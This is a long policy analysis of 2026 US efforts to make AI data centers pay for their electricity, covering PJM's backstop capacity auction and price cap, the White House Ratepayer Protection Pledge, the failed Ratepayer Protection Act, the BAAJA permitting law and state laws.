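The governors had been pressing PJM since June 2025, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*. Ten of them had asked for a say in filling two seats on its board. Late that year, months of talks on data centers among utilities, plant owners, developers and consumer advocates ended in deadlock, according to St. John in *Trump’s plan to make data centers pay for power plants*. At the White House event, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, said PJM had been "too damn slow" to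 connect new plants, according to Hug (2026) in *White House And Governors Call For PJM Emergency Procurement Auction*.

The Statement was not binding. PJM did not sign it, and the White House did not invite PJM to the event. To carry out the plan, PJM would have to file new market rules with FERC, and FERC would have to accept them. The governors promised to use their own powers to make sure data centers paid, but that promise was not binding either.

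Utility Dive reported that PJM's board published its own plan hours later, which also called for a backstop purchase. So PJM would probably have bought extra capacity anyway, and the Statement mattered more for the terms of the purchase.

### Who signs and who pays

The Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) promised that data centers would pay for the new plants "whether they show up and use the power or not", and that the region's residents would not pay "a dime". PJM probably could not guarantee either.

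A data center's utility or retail supplier buys capacity from PJM on behalf of all its customers. Some early reports described technology companies bidding in the auction, but Rob Gramlich, president of the consultancy Grid Strategies, told St. John that there was "no mechanism currently for direct participation of a retail customer". He thought changing this might require new laws in any PJM state.

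A data center that never opens is even harder to charge because it is not anyone's customer. Its developer owes money only if it signed a contract beforehand, and a bankrupt developer pays only what its collateral covers.

Under the Statement, PJM would charge the utilities and suppliers that serve new data centers, and state commissions would create special rates to pass the charge on to the data centers. Much depends on the states, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose PJM makes one utility's area responsible for 1,000 MW of backstop capacity because companies plan 1,000 MW of data centers there. The new plants cost $200 per MW-day more than regular capacity, or $73 million a year. Demand in the area peaks at 10,000 MW, including the data centers.

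| How the state divides the extra $73 million | If all the data centers open | If only half open |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule, so everyone pays by share of peak demand | Data centers $7.3 million, others $65.7 million | Data centers $3.8 million, others $69.2 million |
| Data centers pay for the capacity they use | Data centers $73 million, others nothing | Data centers $36.5 million, others $36.5 million |
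| Data centers pay for the capacity they reserved, with full collateral | Data centers $73 million, others nothing | Data centers $73 million, others nothing |

Only the rule with reserved capacity and collateral would fulfill the Department of Energy's promise. Wisconsin's commission imposed a similar requirement on Oracle, which sued over it.

PJM's eventual design helps the states with part of this. The local utility would assign each customer a share of the backstop capacity, and the charge would follow the data center to whichever supplier it uses. If the utility assigns no shares, PJM would spread the cost over everyone in the area, including households. In its July decision, *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), PJM's board conceded that without state rules "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned." Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC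 to meet capacity shortfall* (2026) reports that PJM told FERC the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers. When SemiAnalysis examined the plan, no PJM state had passed the rules the plan needed.

### How the auction would work

PJM filed its design with FERC on 31 July. The starting target is the gap between the capacity PJM wanted for the year from June 2028 and the amount it bought in its regular auction in July 2026. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) puts the gap at 6,831 MW. PJM then subtracts new supply that utilities and companies have already arranged and demand that large users have committed to cut, so that customers do not pay for the same capacity twice.

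Power plant developers then bid, each naming a price for capacity from a new plant that can open by June 2032. Companies that pay customers to use less electricity when demand peaks can also bid if they have contracts for the full 15 years. A developer bidding 500 MW at $500 per MW-day would have to post about $55 million in collateral.

PJM rejects projects that fail basic checks, ranks the rest by opening date and then by cost, and accepts them until it reaches the target. It pays each winner its own bid, but the average cannot exceed $555 per MW-day. That ceiling is about $203 per kW a year, almost the same as the price of new capacity in the first section's invented example.

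The regular market covers part of the payment. If the regular price is $325, the 500 MW plant receives that, and the backstop adds $175 to reach the plant's $500 bid, or about $32 million a year. Because the arrangement is a contract for differences, the plant would normally pay money back if the regular price rose above $500.

The plant must also offer its capacity in the regular auctions at a price of zero, which ensures that PJM counts it as supply and helps hold down the price for everyone. If the plant opens late, its owner owes 20 percent of its bid price, or about $18 million a year in this example, and after three years of delay PJM cancels the rest of the contract. PJM waives the charge if unfinished grid upgrades are the only cause of the delay.

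All the contracts end in May 2043, regardless of when the plant opens. A plant that starts in June 2032 would get 11 years of guaranteed revenue instead of 15.

Buying the whole 6,831 MW at the ceiling would cost about $1.4 billion a year. At a regular price of $325, the regular market would cover about $810 million of that and the backstop charge would cover the remaining $570 million or so. If PJM's customers shared the charge evenly, a home that needs 2.7 kW of capacity would pay about $1 a month. But PJM would assign more of the charge to areas where demand is growing fastest, so households there could pay considerably more than $1 if their states had no rule.

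PJM is also trying to avoid the problem by introducing data center companies to power plant developers so they can sign contracts with each other. It asked interested companies to come forward in June and expected the matching to take six to nine months. Under these contracts, the technology company pays for the capacity, and PJM reduces the auction's target accordingly. Because the contracts do not depend on a state commission's rule, they are the simplest way to keep the cost away from households.

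### Why technology companies were glad to pay

Technology companies had little reason to fight the plan. A Google spokesperson told Ma and Tang that paying its own way was "table stakes" for Google, meaning the minimum for taking part. Paul Patterson, a utility analyst at Glenrock Associates, said developers wanted "more stability, more certainty and more predictability" about the price, and that 15-year contracts would provide it. He also thought an auction could spare them some local fights over individual projects.

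Some data center developers had said they would rather buy from the grid than directly from a generator. Grid power can be cheaper, and it comes with backup when a plant breaks down or the weather turns extreme. An auction run by PJM would give them new supply while they kept those advantages.

The sums are also small for technology companies. At the $555 ceiling, capacity for a 1 GW data center costs about $203 million a year. Yau and colleagues estimated that a gigawatt brings in $10 billion to $12 billion of revenue, so capacity would cost about 2 percent of that. The revenue from opening even a month earlier could cover several years of the difference between the ceiling and the regular price.

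If technology companies are short of power rather than money, charging them is fair to households but does not get plants built much sooner. NRDC's *Trump Wants PJM to Give the Gas Industry a Multibillion Gift* attributes the holdup in new supply to transmission delays, supply chains, sites and permits, not to a lack of money. NRDC argues that any plant that can be built now should easily find buyers and lenders.

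Gas turbines for new plants would not arrive until 2028 or later because of a backlog of orders, St. John reported, and almost all the gas plants PJM had chosen for faster treatment in 2025 were due in 2030 or later. Nuclear plants usually take about a decade. More than 100 GW of projects, mostly solar, wind and batteries, were waiting for PJM to connect them. A faster connection study may help many of these projects more than a higher price would.

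A 15-year guarantee could help a developer that cannot find a technology company willing to sign a contract that long. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research thought an auction for such guarantees could drive investment in plants, although it might worsen some of PJM's other problems. But Microsoft's 20-year contract with a Chevron subsidiary in Texas shows that the largest companies will make such commitments themselves.

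### Objections from generators, consumer advocates and analysts

Owners of existing power plants had the most to lose from the plan. Shares in Constellation Energy fell 9.7 percent and shares in Talen Energy fell 8.7 percent after the announcement, according to Construction Owners' *Trump Administration, Governors Push PJM for Emergency Auction to Serve Data Centers*. Paul Segal, who runs the generating company LS Power, said an auction funded by large users could be "a useful bridge if it’s truly competitive", but he opposed extending the price cap.

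Under the plan, an existing plant could earn at most $325, while a new one could earn $555 for the same service. One argument for the difference is that existing plants don't need a higher price to get built, and SemiAnalysis had criticized PJM for paying both kinds of plant the same. But a higher price can persuade owners to keep old plants open, and the Department of Energy itself warned that about 40 GW, or 21 percent of PJM's firm capacity, was at risk of retiring by 2030.

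Consumer advocates mostly supported the plan's aim but worried about the details. The Sierra Club endorsed the plan in January. In February, consumer advocates from Maryland, Pennsylvania and Delaware urged PJM in *Reliability Backstop Mechanism* (2026) to add protecting residential customers to its goals, which included reliability, long-term contracts and faster grid connections. They pointed out that the White House and governors had already signed principles that included this protection.

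NRDC's more basic objection was to PJM deciding how much capacity to buy. PJM had first proposed to buy capacity only for utilities that asked it to, as a last resort after private deals. According to NRDC, it then gave in to White House pressure and decided to set the amount itself, sign 15-year contracts and bill utilities later. A company that has to pay for the capacity it requests has a reason to forecast honestly. Under PJM's approach, plant owners get paid even if the data centers never open, and the public may have to cover the cost.

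This is the same stranded-cost problem that state tariffs are meant to solve, but across a whole region. It also affects utilities that forecast carefully, because if one utility or supplier fails to pay its backstop charges, PJM would divide the unpaid amount among the others.

NRDC also thought the terms favored gas plants. Solar farms and batteries do not need 15-year guarantees as much as gas plants do, and many PJM states have laws requiring carbon-free electricity between 2035 and 2045, before or not long after the contracts end. PJM also ignored a plant's location, although a plant far from the data centers may need expensive new lines. These concerns are reasonable, but one feature of the July design favors batteries, because PJM takes the earliest plants first and batteries are usually quicker to build than gas plants.

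Market analysts focused mainly on the precedent the plan would set. *Exploring the New Math Puzzle of a PJM Intervention*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the plan a "radical departure from market norms" because PJM has relied on short-term prices to attract investment. PJM (2026) described the purchase as a one-time measure that would give it time to repair its regular market. But analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected it "to snowball into more", Utility Dive reported in January. They estimated that PJM's shortfalls in its next two auctions could require more than 12.5 GW of new gas plants.

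In late June, PJM's stakeholders voted with a rare degree of consensus for a backstop auction, according to Canary Media's *PJM’s old way of getting power built isn’t working*.

### The price cap and the July 2026 auction

The price cap took effect much sooner than the backstop auction. A settlement between PJM and Shapiro had already kept capacity prices between $175 and $325 per MW-day, before adjustments, for the two years from June 2026. The Statement called for a two-year extension. FERC approved the extension in April 2026, reasoning that the limits would keep prices stable while PJM worked on larger reforms, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

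The July auction was the first under the extension. The price reached the $325 cap across the whole region (ElectronEconomics, 2026, *PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement*), and PJM still fell 6,831 MW, or about 5 percent, short of its requirement. The requirement includes a safety margin, so the shortfall does not make blackouts certain in 2028, but it leaves less room for broken plants and extreme weather. It was also the second regular auction in a row to fall short. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said the results compounded "alarm bells" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’*).

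The cap probably saved customers a lot of money. Without it, the top price on PJM's demand curve for the July auction would have been $555, which is why PJM set the backstop ceiling at that level. Supply was so far below the requirement that the price could have gone that high. Customers would then have owed up to $11.6 billion more for the year, and the home that needs 2.7 kW would have paid about $46 a month for capacity instead of $27.

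Most of that saving comes from the owners of existing plants, not from technology companies. The cap is the part of the Statement that has done most for households, but it has also lowered the bills of the companies Trump wanted to pay more, because their data centers pay the regular capacity price too. If data centers account for 10,000 MW, the cap could save them as much as $840 million a year.

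### FERC's delay and the amended plan

PJM planned to take bids from 30 September to 21 October and name the winners by early December, before its next regular auction. On 29 September FERC accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal*. FERC opened a written hearing on how PJM would divide the cost, how much collateral utilities and suppliers would post, and what a transmission owner would owe if it left PJM. It encouraged PJM to file an improved version instead of going through the hearing.

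Cost allocation was FERC's central concern. FERC chair Swett complained of a PJM "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). The administration supported FERC even though this meant missing the September deadline it had requested for an auction. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urged PJM to comply promptly and to make large users pay for new generation, in line with the pledge technology companies had signed in March.

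The delay may improve the auction. NRDC had warned that developers bidding in September would not know what their grid connections would cost or how long they would take, because PJM would not finish its current studies until November. Bidders in March should have that information.

PJM filed an amended plan on 29 October. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives the new schedule: bids from 1 to 28 March 2027, a final target on 28 April and winners on 10 May. These dates depend on FERC accepting the changes.

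The July version would have divided the cost according to each area's forecast growth in demand between 2026 and 2028. PJM now wants to use only the growth of large users, measured from the actual peak in summer 2026. Local utilities would have to tell PJM how much of this growth is firm. Areas with many new data centers would therefore pay a larger share of the cost, and areas without them would pay little or nothing.

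PJM also lowered the collateral required from utilities and suppliers. In July it had asked for $1.5 million for every megawatt of backstop capacity assigned to them, or more than $10 billion for the full target. The collateral due at the outset would have exceeded the entire backstop charge over 15 years, which would be at most about $8.6 billion at a regular price of $325. The lower amount is easier for utilities to manage, but it leaves other PJM members more exposed if a utility defaults.

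The amended plan also makes the wholesale charge harder to avoid. It removes an exemption for some city-owned and cooperative utilities, and it requires a utility or supplier that leaves PJM to keep paying its share. Within each area, a state still has to decide whether data centers or all customers pay.

### From 6,800 MW to 630 MW

By November, Jefferies analysts had calculated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). In January, Jefferies had expected PJM to buy more than 12.5 GW, though over two auctions.

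A modest change in the forecast can greatly reduce the target because the target is the gap between two much larger numbers. In July PJM wanted about 145,000 MW and bought about 138,000. If the requirement falls by 6,200 MW, or a little over 4 percent, the gap shrinks by about 90 percent. SemiAnalysis, which disputes the plant ratings, calculated that correct ratings would add 3,800 MW of capacity, enough to cover 56 percent of the original gap without building anything.

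Some of the projects in Jefferies' 6,200 MW figure may have been late, some may never have been firm, and utilities may have counted others twice, so Jefferies did not need to assume that companies had canceled them all. Under the amended plan, utilities that report more growth from large users will take on more of the cost. That should discourage inflated forecasts, but a utility could be too cautious and leave out data centers that do open, which would bring the shortage back.

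A smaller purchase would lower the risk that customers will spend 15 years paying for plants nobody needs, but it would fall far short of the $15 billion building program the administration announced. SemiAnalysis put the cost of 3.8 GW of large gas plants at about $10 billion, and at that price 630 MW would cost about $1.7 billion.

Household bills for the year from June 2028 would barely change, because the July auction has already set the regular price. Even with the lower forecast, PJM would have been 630 MW short, so the price would probably have reached the cap anyway. If every state passed the whole backstop charge on to data centers, the data centers would pay at most about $53 million a year for those 630 MW on top of the July price. By comparison, the market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of that auction's charges to data centers.

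## The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

PJM's auction can help only one region, even if it works. In his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026, Trump took his January demand nationwide by announcing the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. He said that technology companies would have to supply their own electricity for AI data centers, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Boak and Daly (2026) noted in *Trump admits the hyperscalers ‘need some PR help’* that he gave few details. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the pledge at the White House on 4 March. Trump said there that the companies "need some PR help" because people think a new data center will raise electricity prices, which he said was "not going to happen."

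### The five commitments

The companies agreed to protect consumers from price increases that data centers cause, and to lower consumers' costs in the long term. In January, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised only not to raise those costs. The table lists the five specific commitments in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

| Commitment | Costs it addresses | What it leaves open |
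|---|---|---|
| Build, bring or buy new power supply and pay its full cost | Electricity used, new plants and, in time, market prices | When and where the plants must open |
| Pay for all the grid upgrades the data centers require | New lines and substations | Which upgrades they require |
| Negotiate separate rates, and pay them even for unused power | Stranded costs | Contract length, exit fees and collateral |
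| Offer backup generators when power is scarce, "whenever possible" | Market prices at the peak, slightly | How often, and at what price |
| Hire and train local workers | None | How many |

The new supply has to come from "new or otherwise additive power plants", so a company cannot meet the pledge by buying the output of a plant that already serves other customers. A restarted reactor, like the one at Three Mile Island, would probably count. The companies also agreed to add extra capacity for the public "where possible". This is a better answer to rising market prices than Microsoft gave in January, but it has no deadline.

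The delay could be expensive for other customers. In the hypothetical capacity auction in the first section, 5,000 MW of new data centers raised the price by $100 per MW-day in a region that buys 130,000 MW. If the effect is proportional, a single 1,000 MW campus would raise the price by $20, and buyers would pay about $950 million more a year. A company that opened its campus in 2027 and its power plant in 2031 would have kept its promise to build new supply, but other customers would have paid almost $3.8 billion extra over those four years. The general promise to prevent price increases covers that cost, but the five specific commitments do not.

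The pledge includes a promise to pay for unused power, which neither company had addressed in its January pledge. Taken literally, this promise is stricter than many large-load tariffs. Oracle's subsidiary in Michigan, for example, must pay for at least 80 percent of its contracted power, while the pledge would require payment for all of it. But the pledge sets no minimum contract length, so a company could pay in full for a few years and then leave.

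The companies promised to "voluntarily negotiate" the separate rates, so a company can keep that promise by negotiating, even if it argues for a rate that doesn't cover its costs. They also agreed to pay "adequate network upgrade costs", meaning the cost of grid improvements beyond a data center's own connection. Virginia's regulators have not yet decided whether data centers should pay for those improvements, and the pledge doesn't settle who judges what is adequate.

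The offer of backup generators was new. If a 1,000 MW campus switched to its own generators during a shortage, the grid would have 1,000 MW more for everyone else. In Cheyenne, Microsoft's contract lets the utility call on the data center's turbines, so the utility could avoid building a plant. The pledge's offer applies only "whenever possible", so a utility is unlikely to rely on it in place of a new plant.

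### What individual companies promised

Most signers restated or praised what they were already doing. OpenAI repeated its January phrase about paying its own way, and Google described a "long-held commitment". Amazon's stated position changed more. In December it had argued that existing rates already covered its costs, but in March it agreed to negotiate new ones.

xAI made the most specific promise. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, said that xAI would develop 1.2 GW of power as the main source for its supercomputer and do the same for every additional data center, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*. She also promised to expand the batteries at its site in Southaven, Mississippi, until they could provide backup power for the city of Memphis. She gave no date for any of this and did not say what kind of power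 plants xAI would build.

Two utilities that were not among the seven signers also made statements. Entergy said its agreements with data centers already protected existing customers. Southern Company said it required large customers to pay their "fair share", the term Peskoe had called squishy.

### A promise without an enforcer

On the same day, Trump signed a proclamation that is more emphatic than the pledge the companies signed. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), which only Trump signed, declares that the companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs will not raise household electricity costs, and that their commitments carry out national policy. But it names no agency to check on the companies and no penalty for breaking their commitments.

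Lena Moffitt, who runs the environmental group Evergreen Action, told Boak and Daly that ratepayers cannot verify whether the companies keep their promises. Jill Tauber of Earthjustice, an environmental law group, wanted laws and regulations instead of a pledge of unclear legal value. CEPR, a progressive think tank, called the pledge a "pinky swear" and argued that companies could publicize it and then do nothing.

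These objections are right about enforcement. The pledge doesn't require companies to report how much new supply they have added, though such a requirement would have been easy to include. State commissions set most of the rates the pledge concerns, and it doesn't change what they can order.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, argued that signing the pledge made the companies accountable to Trump and the public. The pledge has some force with regulators. If a signer objects in a rate case to paying for a power line, a consumer advocate can quote the pledge against it. The commission still has to decide on the evidence, but the company will find it harder to argue that paying is unreasonable.

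Others saw practical benefits in a voluntary agreement. Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that favors lower taxes and less regulation, thought companies should be free to choose between building plants, paying for upgrades and negotiating rates. That freedom is useful because the cheapest solution differs from place to place. Jeff Jakubiak, an energy lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, expected the pledge to lead to more generating capacity than companies would otherwise have built, according to Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026). The article also reported that the pledge came with no new policies to help finance power plants and that developers still faced years-long waits for gas turbines.

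### The expansion of 23 July

By July the pledge had done little to reassure voters, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026). On 23 July, at the Environmental Protection Agency's headquarters, Trump announced many more signers. By the White House's count, the governors of 23 states had signed, along with at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. The White House said that the signers delivered 80 percent of the power that American homes and businesses use, and that the pledge protected 263 million people.

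The 263 million figure measures how widely the pledge has spread by counting people who have a company or governor nearby that has made a promise. It does not measure how well the pledge works. Whether those people have any legal protection depends on their state's tariffs.

The developers may be the most useful addition because their signatures extend the promise to some of the buildings that the technology companies had left out. Microsoft's January pledge left out the data centers it rents, and the March text does not say whether the companies' "data centers" include rented ones. Equinix and Digital Realty, which rent out space in data centers, joined in July.

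Utilities matter because they propose the tariffs and negotiate rates with data center companies, but several said that signing the pledge changed little. In the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026), the chief executive of the utility PPL called the pledge "consistent with our approach" and pointed to tariffs that regulators had already approved. Indiana Michigan Power said it was reaffirming what it already did. If that is true, the pledge gave these utilities' customers little new protection.

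All 23 governors who signed the pledge were Republicans. *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reports that Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them. So the signers did not include the governors of Virginia, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, three of the PJM states where data centers have pushed up capacity charges. All three had signed the White House's plan for PJM in January.

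Trump also promised more than he had in January. "Electricity bills for American families will actually come down," he said, because data center companies would put a lot of leftover electricity into the grid.

The pledge would lower market prices only if the companies added more supply than their data centers use, and soon enough to matter. They agreed to do so only "where possible". Bills can also fall where a utility has spare capacity, but only until data centers use it up. The consulting firm ICF estimated that rising demand could increase monthly bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030. On the average bill of $176 in August 2025, that would be $26 to $70 a month. Data centers are only one source of that demand, but the pledge would have to work very well for bills to fall instead.

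### The White House's examples

The White House said the pledge was already saving people money and gave examples from seven states. The largest figures in its *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) came from Michigan, where it expected DTE's agreements with Google and Oracle to save customers billions of dollars. It also listed about $2 billion in benefits from Amazon's agreement with Entergy in Mississippi, and at least $1.4 billion over 15 years from NiSource's arrangements in Indiana with Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

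The pledge cannot have caused all of this. Michigan's commission approved the Oracle contracts in December 2025, more than two months before Trump announced the pledge. DTE expected only about $300 million from Oracle's campus, so nearly all of the billions would have to come from Google's. The White House gave no dates for the other agreements, and in March both Entergy and Southern Company described such deals as existing practice.

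Some of the examples cover less than the pledge promises. In Louisiana, Meta will pay all the costs of connecting its data center, but the White House did not mention power plants or market prices. In Georgia, Southern Company will freeze base rates through 2029 and save a typical household more than $100 a year. The total bill could still rise, because base rates normally exclude fuel costs.

The Texas example fits Trump's original idea best. The developer Crusoe is supplying a new 900 MW campus in Abilene entirely from on-site gas generators and batteries, so other customers should not have to pay for lines or plants to serve it.

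These agreements may well benefit customers. They show that data center companies will accept such terms, which supports the administration's view that growth is compatible with lower bills. They are weak evidence that signing the pledge at the White House led companies to accept those terms.

### Signs of compliance and resistance

The signers' behavior since March has been mixed. Microsoft asked Nevada to adopt a tariff much like the one the pledge describes, and agreed to pay for the power plant at its Texas campus. But in Virginia it argued against making large customers pay directly for transmission. Oracle sued Wisconsin's commission over the collateral for its share of new power plants. The pledge does not mention collateral, so Oracle did not clearly break it, although a promise to pay for unused power is much weaker without collateral.

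In California, the industry opposed a bill to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, a ratepayer group in the state, told Boak and Daly that the companies signing the pledge were also "opposing efforts at the state level to force them to deliver on their promises".

A company can support a principle and object to a particular bill, perhaps because the bill would charge the company more than the cost of serving it. Freedman's complaint is still serious, because the pledge leaves enforcement to the states. If the signers resist state rules, they weaken the main way of holding them to the pledge.

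### Congress votes on requiring states to consider it

The Ratepayer Protection Act was the first attempt to put the pledge into law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 52–0 in July, and the full House passed it 417–3 on 16 September. Google and Microsoft backed it, according to *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026).

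The bill was much weaker than those votes suggest. It would have required state commissions only to consider rules making data centers of more than 100 MW pay for the power plants and lines they need. Each commission would have had one year to start and two years to finish, and could then have rejected the rules, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). The bill's backers often overstated what it did. The office of North Dakota Republican Rep. Julie Fedorchak (2026) said it required upfront financial assurances, which would help with stranded costs, but states could have rejected those too.

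Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate's energy committee, blocked quick passage on 17 September and offered his own bill. It would have required large users to finance the grid infrastructure they need and given them reliable transmission service in exchange. Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, then blocked Heinrich's bill.

On 30 September the House bill won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed to advance. Only four Democrats supported it. John Barrasso, a Republican leader, accused Democrats of blocking relief for ratepayers. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, replied that the bill did nothing to establish the requirement it was supposed to be about (Boudreaux, 2026, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans from data center*).

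Durbin was right about the text, but a requirement to consider new rules could have pushed slower states to act, and it would have given consumer advocates a formal proceeding to make their case in. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reported that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a shift to large-load tariffs already under way. If so, the bill's failure made little difference in the states that had already adopted such tariffs.

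The Center for Data Innovation raised a separate objection in *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026), after the House committee narrowed the bill from all customers above 100 MW to data centers alone. The think tank pointed out that a steel mill or chip factory of the same size would put the same demand on the grid. That is a good argument about fairness, although data centers probably account for most new customers that large.

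### The permitting law of 3 December

Congress then passed a much broader law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other infrastructure. The Senate approved it on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*).

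Unlike the pledge, BAAJA legally requires data centers to pay, but its supporters describe the requirement differently. ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) describes it as covering data centers' own grid connections. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island who helped lead the effort, said it covered the grid upgrades that current and future data centers need. Energy Secretary Wright went further, saying developers now have to supply power, bring money up front and make sure that electricity prices in the surrounding community do not rise.

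The difference matters greatly to households because higher wholesale prices caused most of the increase in Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas. If BAAJA covers only connections and upgrades, it would mainly address the smaller part of the increase in a market like Texas. If Wright is correct, it could cover nearly everything Trump asked for in January, but regulators would need a way to measure how much each data center had raised local prices.

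The faster permits could help with market prices by letting new plants and lines open sooner, but they could also help companies build data centers sooner. The law's effect on electricity bills will depend partly on whether supply or demand grows faster. *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight* (Lavelle, 2026) reports that opponents feared the law would speed up the data center boom. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) called it "very much a data center bill" because a lack of power was the biggest obstacle to building data centers, even though they are not the main subject of its text.

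FERC was already working on the same problem, and grid operators had filed their responses to its June orders only weeks before Trump signed the law. FERC will probably have to check those proposals against BAAJA, so the new requirement may take some time to affect what data centers pay.

### State laws

States can act on retail rates directly, and dozens of legislatures and commissions have moved to make data centers pay for their electricity and for the new plants and transmission it requires. In May, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses. The law explicitly protects small businesses, which Microsoft's stated goal in January did not.

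Oklahoma's legislature sent its governor a similar bill that month, after a unanimous vote in the state Senate. It covers new facilities that add at least 75 MW of demand, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *House Advances Rep. Boles' Bill to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). Its threshold is lower than the 100 MW in Wisconsin's tariff, so fewer data centers could stay on ordinary rates. Like the federal bill, Oklahoma's bill excludes traditional industrial customers.

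In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, instead signed an order banning large new data centers for a year. The ban prevents new costs from reaching households, at least for that year, but households also lose any savings from spreading the grid's existing costs over more customers.

### Whether voters were persuaded

The pledge does not seem to have won over many voters. MeriTalk's July article on the pledge's expansion noted that some polls found many Americans uncomfortable with data centers being built nearby. Such polls measure general opposition, not whether people believe the companies will pay.

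In Texas, opposition had spread into rural areas that usually vote Republican. Governor Greg Abbott signed the pledge in July, but his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, kept campaigning on the issue and said of data centers, "We're all footing the bill."

The November elections give stronger evidence of public opinion. SEJ's *Congress Looks to Charge Data Centers Billions in Sweeping Energy Plan* (2026) carried a report that voters had "lashed out at data centers", and local ballot measures went against the facilities almost everywhere. Many voters also worried about water, land, pollution and jobs, so some would probably have voted the same way even if they had trusted every company to pay its full electricity costs.
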